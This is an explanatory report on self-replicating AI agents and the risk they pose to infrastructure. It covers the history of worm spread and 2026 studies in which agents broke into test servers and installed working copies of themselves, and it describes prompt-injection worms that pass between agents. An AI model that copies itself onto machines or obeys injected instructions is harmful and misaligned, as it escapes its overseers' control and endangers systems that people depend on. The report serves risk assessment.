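# Could someone use self-replicating AI to disrupt critical infrastructure? The threat and the limits of computing power and access

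## What the question asks: worms, botnets, AI agents and infrastructure

Self-replicating AI is an AI agent that sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, where the copy can do the same. In 2026 several research groups built or tested such programs inside closed networks. Their work raised the question of whether someone could deliberately release one to cut off power, water or telephone service. Nearly forty years of experience with self-copying software, going back to the Morris worm of 1988, provides part of the answer. The rest depends on the memory, processing time and electricity that an AI model uses whenever it runs, resources that older malicious software hardly needed.

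### Worms, exploits and botnets

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person acting at each step. The usual modern example is WannaCry, which encrypted files on computers in some 150 countries in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the word a little more loosely to include early email worms, which spread only when somebody opened an attachment.

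A worm commonly gets into a computer by using an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The US National Security Agency wrote the exploit that WannaCry used. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and by the end of June both WannaCry and a second worm, NotPetya, had used it. A patch is a software update that closes such a flaw. Once a machine's owner has installed the right patch, a worm that relies on that exploit alone can no longer get in.

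A botnet is a set of compromised devices that someone controls as a group. The Storm Worm built one that its operators could use to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it stopped responding. Worms and botnets often go together, but neither requires the other. The NotPetya worm destroyed the data on the machines it reached without giving anyone control of them.

### What an AI model adds

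The models here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, which a computer must load to run the model. A "9B" model has nine billion of these numbers. The weights of the largest models fill hundreds of gigabytes, while the WannaCry worm took up only a few megabytes.

Inference means running a trained model to get output. When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, every word of the reply takes memory, computing time and power. An ordinary worm uses almost none of these, which is one reason it can spread through old, weak machines.

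Where a model runs determines who pays that cost and who can see what the model is doing. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Claude, made by Anthropic, is a hosted model, so Anthropic can look for abuse and act on it, whereas nobody can monitor a downloaded model on a private machine in the same way. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company gives the groups behind such abuse internal labels so that it can track them.

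An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and pursue a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, runs a program, reads the error message, edits the code and tries again until the program works. The worry is that a worm could use the same trial and error to spread. WannaCry had only one way into a machine, whereas an agent could examine each unfamiliar machine and look for whichever weakness that machine has, so no single patch would stop it everywhere.

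An AI agent is self-replicating if it starts a copy of itself on another machine and that copy can start another on a third. An agent that breaks into a server and steals a file has not replicated, and neither has one that copies its weights to a disk where nothing runs them.

### Three things called "AI worms"

Researchers and reporters call very different programs "AI worms", and the limits on one program often do not apply to another.

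A worm can consist only of text. Many people now run agents that read messages, keep notes and post to shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies instructions that an outsider places where such an agent will read them. The agent stores the instructions, later obeys them and passes them on to other agents. In tests on three open-source agent systems, the text made three hops between different systems with no human help after the first message. The attacker in the study uses no conventional software flaw and never touches the model's weights. The text also needs no computing power of its own, since each agent it reaches is already running at its owner's expense. But it can spread only where there are agents to read it, and Zha and Wang propose stopping it there, by not letting stored text from an untrusted source steer an agent's riskier actions later.

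The phrase also covers malware that sends queries to a hosted model. Only a small program spreads, and the model stays in the provider's data centre, so the malware doesn't have to move or run the weights. However, the copies depend on a company that can notice the pattern of queries and close the accounts they use. When it does, all the copies that relied on those accounts lose access to the model at the same time.

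The remaining kind, the main subject of what follows, runs its own model on the machines it captures. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a worm that carries its weights as it spreads, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs the model on the victim's hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, reports on a Toronto-led prototype that never left an isolated test network. Such a worm doesn't use a provider to run its model, so a provider's refusals, content filters and account closures can't stop it. Zhou and Freeman add that there would be no central point from which to shut it off.

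The main weakness of self-replicating AI is the size of the model it has to copy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports security experts' doubts that an AI could do this unnoticed, since sending hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Zhou and Freeman looked at much smaller models, which fit on cheap household devices. The threat therefore depends partly on how small a model can be and still do the work.

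A worm's speed is usually measured by its doubling time, the time it takes for the number of infected machines to double. Twenty doublings turn one infected machine into about a million. That would take less than a day if the number doubled every hour, but two months if it doubled every three days, which would give defenders more time to respond. Real outbreaks slow down sooner as they run out of machines they can infect. Zhou and Freeman think a worm on household devices might take days to double.

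This question is separate from two related ones. The first is how much risk comes from worms that people write with the help of AI. Halstead and Righetti estimate that risk, but they leave out worms that act as agents and change their own code after release. Their figures are useful for judging what worms cost and who might launch them, but much less useful for judging whether a model can keep itself running on captured hardware. The second is whether an AI would copy itself unprompted, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats separately from deliberate release. Agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, usually after something specific in the situation triggered it, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. When a rogue actor releases an agent, a human supplies the goal, so the agent doesn't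 need to decide on its own to copy itself. A rogue actor here means a person, criminal group, terrorist group or state agency that releases self-replicating software on purpose. Russia's release of NotPetya against Ukraine fits this definition, although NotPetya contained no AI.

### What counts as disrupting infrastructure

Power, water and communications companies have offices with email and billing systems. Many also have operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. At a waterworks, OT includes the controller that starts a pump when the tank runs low, but not the computer that prints the bills. Whether an intruder can get from the office systems to the OT often depends on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that control of one part does not give access to the rest. In a well-segmented waterworks,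 someone who takes over the billing computer cannot send a command to the pump. Guan and colleagues expect even basic segmentation to limit the reach of a worm like theirs substantially.

Disruption stops a service for hours or days, whereas destruction damages equipment. The cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut off electricity for some hours. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at an Iranian nuclear site, ruined centrifuges, which a restart could not repair. Halstead and Righetti list the attacks on Ukraine's grid and Stuxnet together under physical damage, which suits their purpose but hides the difference in recovery. Wiped data fits neither definition perfectly, but it belongs with disruption because the pumps and transformers survive, even if a company may need weeks to rebuild its systems.

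Harm can also be deliberate or a side effect. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe losses around the world, which Halstead and Righetti put at roughly $10 billion in total. The Melissa worm of 1999 damaged no data on the machines it infected, but the traffic it generated shut networks down. Causing this kind of side effect requires no access to OT or knowledge of how a pump works, but whoever releases the worm cannot choose which service fails, where, or for how long. Evidence that a careless release could knock out some service somewhere therefore does not establish the much stronger claim that a rogue actor could black out a chosen city.

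### The claim in six premises

For a rogue actor to disrupt infrastructure with self-replicating AI, six things have to be true:

1. An agent can break into machines it has not seen.
2. It can run a working copy of itself there.
3. It can obtain enough computing to go on.
4. It can reach the systems on which power, water or communications depend, and do serious harm.
5. It lasts long enough before defenders remove it.
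6. Someone able to release it is willing to.

Halstead and Righetti use only three factors for ordinary worms: what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and how much damage follows. Premises 2 and 3 add little for an ordinary worm because it runs on nearly anything it infects. An AI worm might satisfy one premise and fail the other. For example, a copy that starts on an office server satisfies premise 2, but premise 3 fails if that server is the only machine in the building with enough memory and the model on it responds too slowly to get anything done.

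Premise 4 is demanding in a different way. According to Halstead and Righetti, a worm that damages data depends on one very hard step, developing a powerful exploit, whereas attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of capabilities. There is also no agreed definition of "serious". California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. A two-hour power cut in one small town would be a disruption, but it would fall short of both thresholds.

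The claim requires every premise to hold, so their probabilities multiply. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. If each of the six premises has a probability of 80%, the claim has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If premise 4 alone drops to 5%, the total falls to 0.8⁵ × 0.05, or about 1.6%, and it could not exceed 5% even if the other five premises were certain. If a new experiment then showed agents breaking into office computers with near certainty, raising premise 1 from 80% to 99%, the total would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

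Each number in the product should be the probability of a premise *given that the earlier ones hold*. Estimating the six separately and multiplying the results assumes that the premises are independent, and some of them plainly are not. Premises 1 and 5, for example, might both depend on whether a far more capable open-weight model appears, since such a model could be better both at getting in and at surviving removal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a model has a 50% chance of appearing, and that each premise has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 10% chance if it does not. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The correct probability that both hold is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41%.

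One premise being true can also make another less likely. A worm that quickly seizes a lot of computing power satisfies premise 3, but it also becomes conspicuous, which may make premise 5 fail. If half of all releases grow fast, with a 90% chance of enough computing power and a 10% chance of lasting, and the other half grow slowly, with those chances reversed, each premise again averages 50%. Multiplying those averages again gives 25%, but both premises hold only 9% of the time.

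Willingness, the sixth premise, also depends on the other five. Halstead and Righetti observe that individual hackers regularly launched worms from 1998 to 2005, and that better security explains much of the decline since then. If the first five premises became easy to satisfy, more people might try, and the number of attempts would then matter. If a single release had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure, like the others), twenty independent attempts would have about a 33% chance of at least one success. That figure assumes the attempts are independent. If all twenty would fail at the same barrier, such as well-segmented controls at every plant they reached, the later attempts would add almost nothing to the chance of success.

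## How fast worms and botnets have spread, and what slowed them

Researchers describe the spread of a worm through a network with the same equation they use for the spread of a disease through a population. Each infected machine sends the worm to others, so the number of infected machines grows faster as it gets larger, until the worm begins to run out of machines with the flaw it exploits. Researchers have measured several outbreaks since 2001 closely enough to test the equation.

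### The growth equation

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, use a standard model from epidemiology in which every vulnerable machine is either susceptible or infected:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here t is time and i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, from 0 to 1. The rate at which that share grows is di/dt. The contact rate β (beta) is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Some of those machines already have the worm, so the equation multiplies by 1 − i, the uninfected share.

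At the start almost nothing is infected and 1 − i is close to 1. Growth is then exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. By the time half the machines are infected, half of all successful contacts are wasted on machines that already have the worm. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

In this formula e is about 2.718 and T is the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines are infected.

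*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of machines infected by Slammer, a worm of January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. In the logistic model, that makes the growth rate β about 0.693/8.5, or 0.0815 per second. Suppose the worm started on one of 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly the number the researchers saw infected. Half would be infected after ln(74,999)/0.0815, or 138 seconds. Reaching 90% would take another ln(9)/0.0815, or 27 seconds, for a total of about 2 minutes 45 seconds. Getting from 90% to 99% would take 29 more seconds, longer than the first three doublings.

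The count of 75,000 is a lower bound, but with the same doubling time, twice as many machines would add only 8.5 seconds to each of these times. Assuming that β stays constant causes a larger error. The real worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because its traffic had filled the networks it was using, though it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, Moore and colleagues break β down further:

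β = rN/2³²

N is the number of vulnerable machines, r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses in the version of internet addressing these worms searched. Early on, each machine infected by Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 addresses per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the growth rate is 4,000 × 75,000/4.3 billion, or about 0.07 per second, which is close to the value from the doubling time. A worm that exploits a rarer flaw spreads more slowly and can infect fewer machines. If only 20,000 machines had shared the flaw Slammer used, its doubling time would have been about 32 seconds instead of 8.5.

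These figures are averages, and luck in the first few infections can change an outbreak considerably. When Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times, it infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours. A defender who wanted to be prepared for 95 of the 100 runs would have had to plan for 80% of vulnerable machines being infected in that time.

### Morris, Code Red and Slammer

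Robert Morris released his worm at 6 p.m. on 2 November 1988. Moore, Shannon and Brown recount in *Code-Red* that by 12:34 a.m. the next day, Andy Sudduth of Harvard was warning other users that a virus might be loose on the internet. Machines across the United States were slowing to a halt because copies of the worm were using all their processing power. The worm infected several thousand computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of those then online.

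Thirteen years later, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had released a patch for more than three weeks earlier. An earlier version of the worm had spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses, so most attempts hit machines that were already infected or couldn't be infected. The only change in the version of 19 July 2001 was that each copy tried different addresses. New infections peaked at over 2,000 a minute, and the worm stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time, as it was programmed to.

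Published figures for Code Red's doubling time differ. Several later papers, including the Slammer report, give 37 minutes, but the curve that Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted to their data has a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 26 minutes. The 37-minute figure may come from dividing an hour by 1.6, which gives the time in which the number of infected machines grows by a factor of 2.7 rather than 2. By either figure, Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer.

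Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software. The program was 376 bytes long, about four lines of print, against some 4,000 bytes for Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) traces Slammer's speed to that small size. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. In one case the researchers recorded 26,000 tries per second.

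Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic caused flight cancellations, put cash machines out of service and disabled the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

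The worm also got into Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's separate line into the company network bypassed it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), computers at the site slowed down during the morning, and by 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost a display that summarises safety readings. It stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the plant kept working.

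CBS News reported that the Davis-Besse reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, and that neither of the lost systems formally counted as safety equipment. The incident is good evidence that worm traffic alone can take away some of the operators' screens for hours, but not that a worm can operate a reactor.

### Conficker and Mirai

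Slammer came towards the end of a period when, according to Halstead and Righetti, worms written by individuals infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers that lacked a patch. It also spread on USB sticks, so it could reach machines without an internet connection. In January 2011, variants were still on more than five million computers.

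Conficker mainly shows how long an infection can last. Defenders seized the channel its operators used to send it orders, and the operators abandoned the botnet. Yet *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the seizure. A botnet that is useless to its makers can persist because many owners never clean their machines.

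In 2016, Mirai infected household devices, mainly security cameras, video recorders and home routers, by trying default passwords that owners had never changed. It was only partly a worm. Infected devices searched for other vulnerable devices, but they reported what they found to a central server, and a separate program installed the malware.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the botnet for seven months. On 1 August 2016, after a two-hour preliminary search from a single address, 834 devices began searching for others to infect within the botnet's first minute. About 11,000 devices were infected within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The paper gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, but this can describe only part of the first day, because growth from 11,000 to 64,500 is about two and a half doublings and would take a little over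 three hours at that pace.

The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It rose briefly to 600,000 at the end of November, after someone adapted the program to use a flaw in another set of home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by late February. The second rise fits the equation well, because Mirai had already infected most of the devices that its list of passwords could open, and the new flaw let it infect others.

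Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites and networks with traffic. On 21 October 2016 they attacked Dyn, a company that helped run the system that turns site names into numerical addresses. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although the attackers had not touched those companies' own computers. Antonakakis and colleagues had a sample of about 107,000 addresses that took part in the attack, and 71% matched devices they had seen searching for others to infect with Mirai, so other machines may also have joined in. The same attackers were also hitting gaming services, and the Dyn servers they targeted handled names for Sony's PlayStation network. They probably meant to disrupt gaming and caused the wider outage as a side effect.

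### The television-box botnets of 2025 and 2026

Recent botnets are larger than Mirai, but some hardly spread by themselves. The biggest is BadBox 2.0, which consists mostly of cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors that run Android software without Google's certification. HUMAN Security, a company that investigates advertising fraud, put it at more than a million devices in March 2025. Google put it at more than ten million when it sued the operators that July. The operators use the devices to fake clicks on advertisements and to sell access to the owners' internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary home.

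The FBI warned in June 2025 that criminals infected devices with the BadBox software either before they were sold or when the buyer downloaded apps during set-up. One device does not normally infect another, so the botnet grows with device sales, and the logistic equation does not describe its growth.

Aisuru is much closer to Mirai. Its makers built it on Mirai's code, which Mirai's author had published in September 2016. Infected devices search the internet for routers, cameras and recorders with known flaws. But in 2025 the operators gained many of their routers at once by tampering with a manufacturer's update server. Estimates of its size differ widely. XLab, a Chinese security research group, estimated around 300,000 devices in September 2025, while Cloudflare, which protects websites against floods of traffic, estimated one to four million later that year. Cloudflare also measured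 an Aisuru attack at 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times as large as Mirai's record attack on the journalist Brian Krebs in 2016.

Kimwolf, which XLab links to the same operators, had reached roughly two million devices by the beginning of 2026, most of them Android television boxes. It too makes money from floods of traffic and from renting out home connections. Many of the boxes were sold with software that already let strangers route traffic through them. Kimwolf's operators got in through the services that rented out those connections, rather than relying on infected boxes to find others.

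Totals based on internet addresses can overstate the number of infected devices, because household devices change address often and may be counted many times. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai searching for new victims from 55.4 million addresses, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Moore, Shannon and Brown similarly counted two million addresses infected with Code Red over two weeks in August 2001, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

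The television boxes are evidence that someone can assemble millions of weak devices and keep control of them. They are much weaker evidence that self-replicating AI could reach that many unaided, since the operators reached devices partly through the supply chain.

### What slowed spread without anyone stepping in

The supply of vulnerable machines sets the upper limit on every outbreak. In its second outbreak, on 1 August 2001, Code Red infected more than 20,000 new machines an hour from 13:00 to 17:00 Universal Time, then slowed as it ran out of new ones. It reached about 275,000 addresses that day, compared with 359,000 in July. Moore, Shannon and Brown attribute the gap to owners who had installed the patch in the meantime. The number of patched machines grew by only 1.5% a day in the last week of July, but the second outbreak prompted owners to raise the patched share from 32% to 64%.

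Fast worms also slow their own spread. Within minutes, Slammer's copies were competing for the same bandwidth, so each new infection added less to the total speed than the one before. The worm peaked at 55 million attempts per second after about three minutes. Some networks then failed under the load, which stopped infected machines inside them from infecting machines outside.

Congestion may also explain part of Code Red's course. The simple equation implies that nearly every vulnerable server online had the worm by 19:00 on 19 July. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) argue in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that the true figure was about 60%. They point out that the worm's traffic fell in the last hours before midnight, whereas the simple model predicts that it would have stayed at its peak. Their own model fits better because it lowers the contact rate as routers become congested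 and removes machines that people patch, disconnect or shield. Since it combines both effects, it does not show how much of the slowdown came from congestion the worm itself caused.

Restarting a machine can also remove an infection. Code Red, Slammer and Mirai existed only in the machine's working memory, which a restart clears. The machine is still vulnerable afterwards and can catch the worm again, so what matters is whether infection outpaces restarts. The equation then needs one more term:

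di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

Here γ (gamma) is the rate at which infected machines lose the worm. The outbreak dies out if γ is greater than β. If γ is smaller, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β.

Slammer's early contact rate was about 7,000 new machines per infected machine per day, so one restart a day would have made no noticeable difference. Restarts can have a large effect on a slower worm. In an invented example, each infected device infects one new device every two days. If devices restart every four days on average, the infection settles at half of the vulnerable population. If they restart every day, it disappears. This matters for the kind of AI worm on household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe, which might take days to double. Restarts would not stop every program. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm of August 2001 that used the same flaw as Code Red, survived them.

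Different malware often competes for the same machines. CodeRedII displaced Code Red from many servers, and Code Red came back after CodeRedII shut down, as programmed, that October. Mirai removed competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, from each device it took over. After Mirai's source code became public, Antonakakis and colleagues distinguished 33 separate groups of control servers, and some operators used their botnets to attack other operators' servers. This competition limits how many devices any one operator controls, but the devices stay infected.

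Programming mistakes slowed some worms too. Code Red's first version is the clearest case. Slammer also had errors in how it picked addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. Moore and colleagues think the copies together still covered nearly all of it, because they started at different points.

### Small programs and shared flaws

The two fastest worms here were tiny, and each exploited a single flaw shared by tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. This let them spread by trying addresses without knowing which were vulnerable. Only about one address in 57,000 led to a machine that Slammer could infect, but each infected machine made thousands of tries per second, and a failed try used almost no resources. Mirai had to guess passwords and ran on weak devices with poor connections. Most of these devices searched at under 250 bytes per second, roughly 6,000 times slower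 than a machine infected with Slammer, and the number of infected devices took over an hour to double.

An AI worm that carries its own model has to copy a file millions of times the size of Slammer and run the model on each machine, so r in the equation is much lower. But N is larger because the agent can exploit more than one flaw, and it would not need to try 57,000 addresses to find one victim.

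Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds against one machine in ten and spends an hour on each attempt, including the time to set up its copy. Each copy then infects a new machine every ten hours on average, so the number of infected machines doubles about every seven hours. That is some 3,000 times slower than Slammer, but one infected machine would still become a thousand in about three days if nothing removed the copies. If the success rate were one in a hundred, the same growth would take about a month.

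## Can an AI agent break in and copy itself? The test results

Until 2026, researchers mostly tested the first two premises separately. Some tested whether an agent could break into an unfamiliar computer. Others gave an agent access to a second computer and tested whether it could set up a working copy of a model there. In May and June 2026, two research groups published tests that combined these steps. In both, agents broke into machines and started copies that attacked other machines. But the researchers had planted a flaw in every target and left it undefended, so the success rates do not show how often agents would succeed on a real company's network.

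### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, getting the money or computing power to run copies, and keeping access to those computers. The institute wrote 20 groups of tasks to measure these abilities. Its announcement lists the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

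The institute tested seven leading models on the tasks. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to 9 groups. Allowing ten tries is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed a simulated identity check completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models posed no immediate threat of replicating on their own, but warned that this could change quickly.

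*RepliBench* only tests the parts of the process separately. If a model fails a necessary part, that is good evidence that it cannot replicate, but a model that passes every part might still be unable to carry them out in sequence.

A rogue actor could do without two of the four abilities, because nobody has to steal the weights of an open-weight model, and a worm that runs on captured machines doesn't have to rent servers or pass an identity check. The worm still has to install copies and keep them running, the tasks on which the models of 2025 did worst. Those results were therefore reassuring about deliberate release too, but not for long. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute saw the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments.

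Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more worrying conclusion than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had judged that their own models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan, Dai and colleagues followed the same test procedure but wrote better software to connect the models to their tools (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). More than ten models then copied themselves to another device, according to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, including some with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70% of its trials. In some runs the copy made another copy. The agent had access to the target device from the start, so these results support premise 2 and leave premise 1 open.

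### Breaking into an unfamiliar server

Fudan researchers later tested only the break-in (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). They gave 19 models the network address of a server and told them to take control of it. They built 300 servers, ten for each of 30 publicly known flaws in free software. Half of the servers also ran one service with no known flaw, and the other half ran three, so the agent had to work out which service was vulnerable. A model succeeded if it could run its own commands on the server.

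Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, breaking into 69.3% of the simpler servers and 68.7% of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The lowest score, 10.7%, came from Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released in 2024. A worm can run its own model only if the worm's maker has the model's weights, so the open-weight results matter more here. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model in the test, broke into about 53% of the simpler servers. Qwen3-32B, which is small enough that a worm could more plausibly carry it, broke into about 29%.

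These figures probably overstate how often a single attempt works, because the researchers counted a server as broken into if the model succeeded in any of three tries. If all the simpler servers were equally hard for Gemini, its 69.3% would mean it succeeded in about 33% of individual tries. If it always got into some servers and never into the rest, it would have succeeded in 69% of tries. The true rate is presumably between the two.

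The extra services made little difference to the average success rate across the 19 models, which fell from about 39% with one extra service to about 36% with three. This partly answers the criticism that test machines are too simple, although every server still had a flaw for the agent to find.

Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of failures to the limits of the general-purpose tools they had supplied, and 42% to the model using those tools badly. Better tools might therefore raise the scores without any improvement in the models. Better models would probably raise them too, because scores correlated strongly with general ability as measured by LiveBench, a broad test of language models (0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others).

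The Fudan test is good evidence for premise 1 where a server has a known, unpatched flaw. The paper notes that control of one server is only a first step, and that real networks often have active defences and decoy machines to catch intruders. The test also leaves out the computing power needed to run the model. The agents reached every model over a network connection and never had to move one. The open-weight models that the team hosted ran on a server with eight powerful GPUs, the processors that run most AI models.

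Results for very small models are much weaker. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), an agent with an 8B model completed about 11% of 55 tasks on a practice machine full of deliberate flaws. It was most reliable when a scan of the machine had already revealed an obvious way in.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, combined the two steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent worked from a machine that held a model's weights, and a second machine ran a website with a single flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine, obtain a login and install a complete copy of the model and its agent software. Nobody helped the agent, and the researchers counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

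| Model working as the agent | Weights it copied | Runs it did not refuse | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
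| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

When the agent ran on a Claude or GPT model, it had to install a different model, because those models are hosted and it had no file of their weights to copy. The researchers gave it the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They included the hosted models to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they catch up. A worm launched with Opus 4.6 would succeed in making its first copy 81% of the time, but that copy would run on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time on the same target.

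For the hosted models, copying was harder than breaking in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only six. GPT-5 obtained the login in 46 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29, so most of the improvement between the two Claude models was in copying. Qwen3.6-27B had trouble with both steps, taking control in 28 of 48 runs and producing a working copy in 16 of those 28.

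The samples are small. With 12 successes in 36 runs, the true rate for GPT-5.4 could reasonably be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the range for Qwen3.6-27B is nearly as wide. Their identical scores of 33% therefore do not show that they are equally capable. The jump from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15%. That lower rate is arguably fairer for a hosted model, because the provider controls the model and can strengthen its refusals. The rate that excludes refusals is a better guide for open-weight models, since their developers can't control what others do with the weights. Palisade also found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently.

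Palisade lists many limitations of its tests. The websites had easily exploited flaws and none of the defences a real site might have, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each one exposed login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target, so the agent never had to search the internet for a vulnerable machine, and every target had enough memory and disk space for the model. The researchers think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

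The researchers reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research shows open-weight models getting better at hacking. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the success rates describe copying after an easy break-in and give little idea of how often an agent would get into a well-run server.

The researchers also explicitly told the agent to break in and copy itself. That is realistic for a deliberate release, because a rogue actor would give the same instruction.

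One expert quoted by Live Science objected that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate currently because it needs so many resources. Palisade's result is compatible with this, since the models that copied themselves were much smaller. The smallest of them, Qwen3.6-27B, did best.

A later result supports this. In October 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a newer relative of one of the models in the Fudan test.

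### Copies that make further copies

An outbreak grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. To do that, a copy has to try more than three suitable machines if 33% of attempts succeed, or about 17 if 6% do.

Palisade measured how well copies of Qwen3.5-122B performed by saving a machine that an agent had set up and using it to attack a new target with a different flaw. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Worse copies do not seem to explain the decline, because the agents gained full control of the first target in 64% of runs and of the later targets in 94% and 96%. More runs failed at the next step than at any other, because the agent that had broken in often did not start the second agent that was supposed to install the model.

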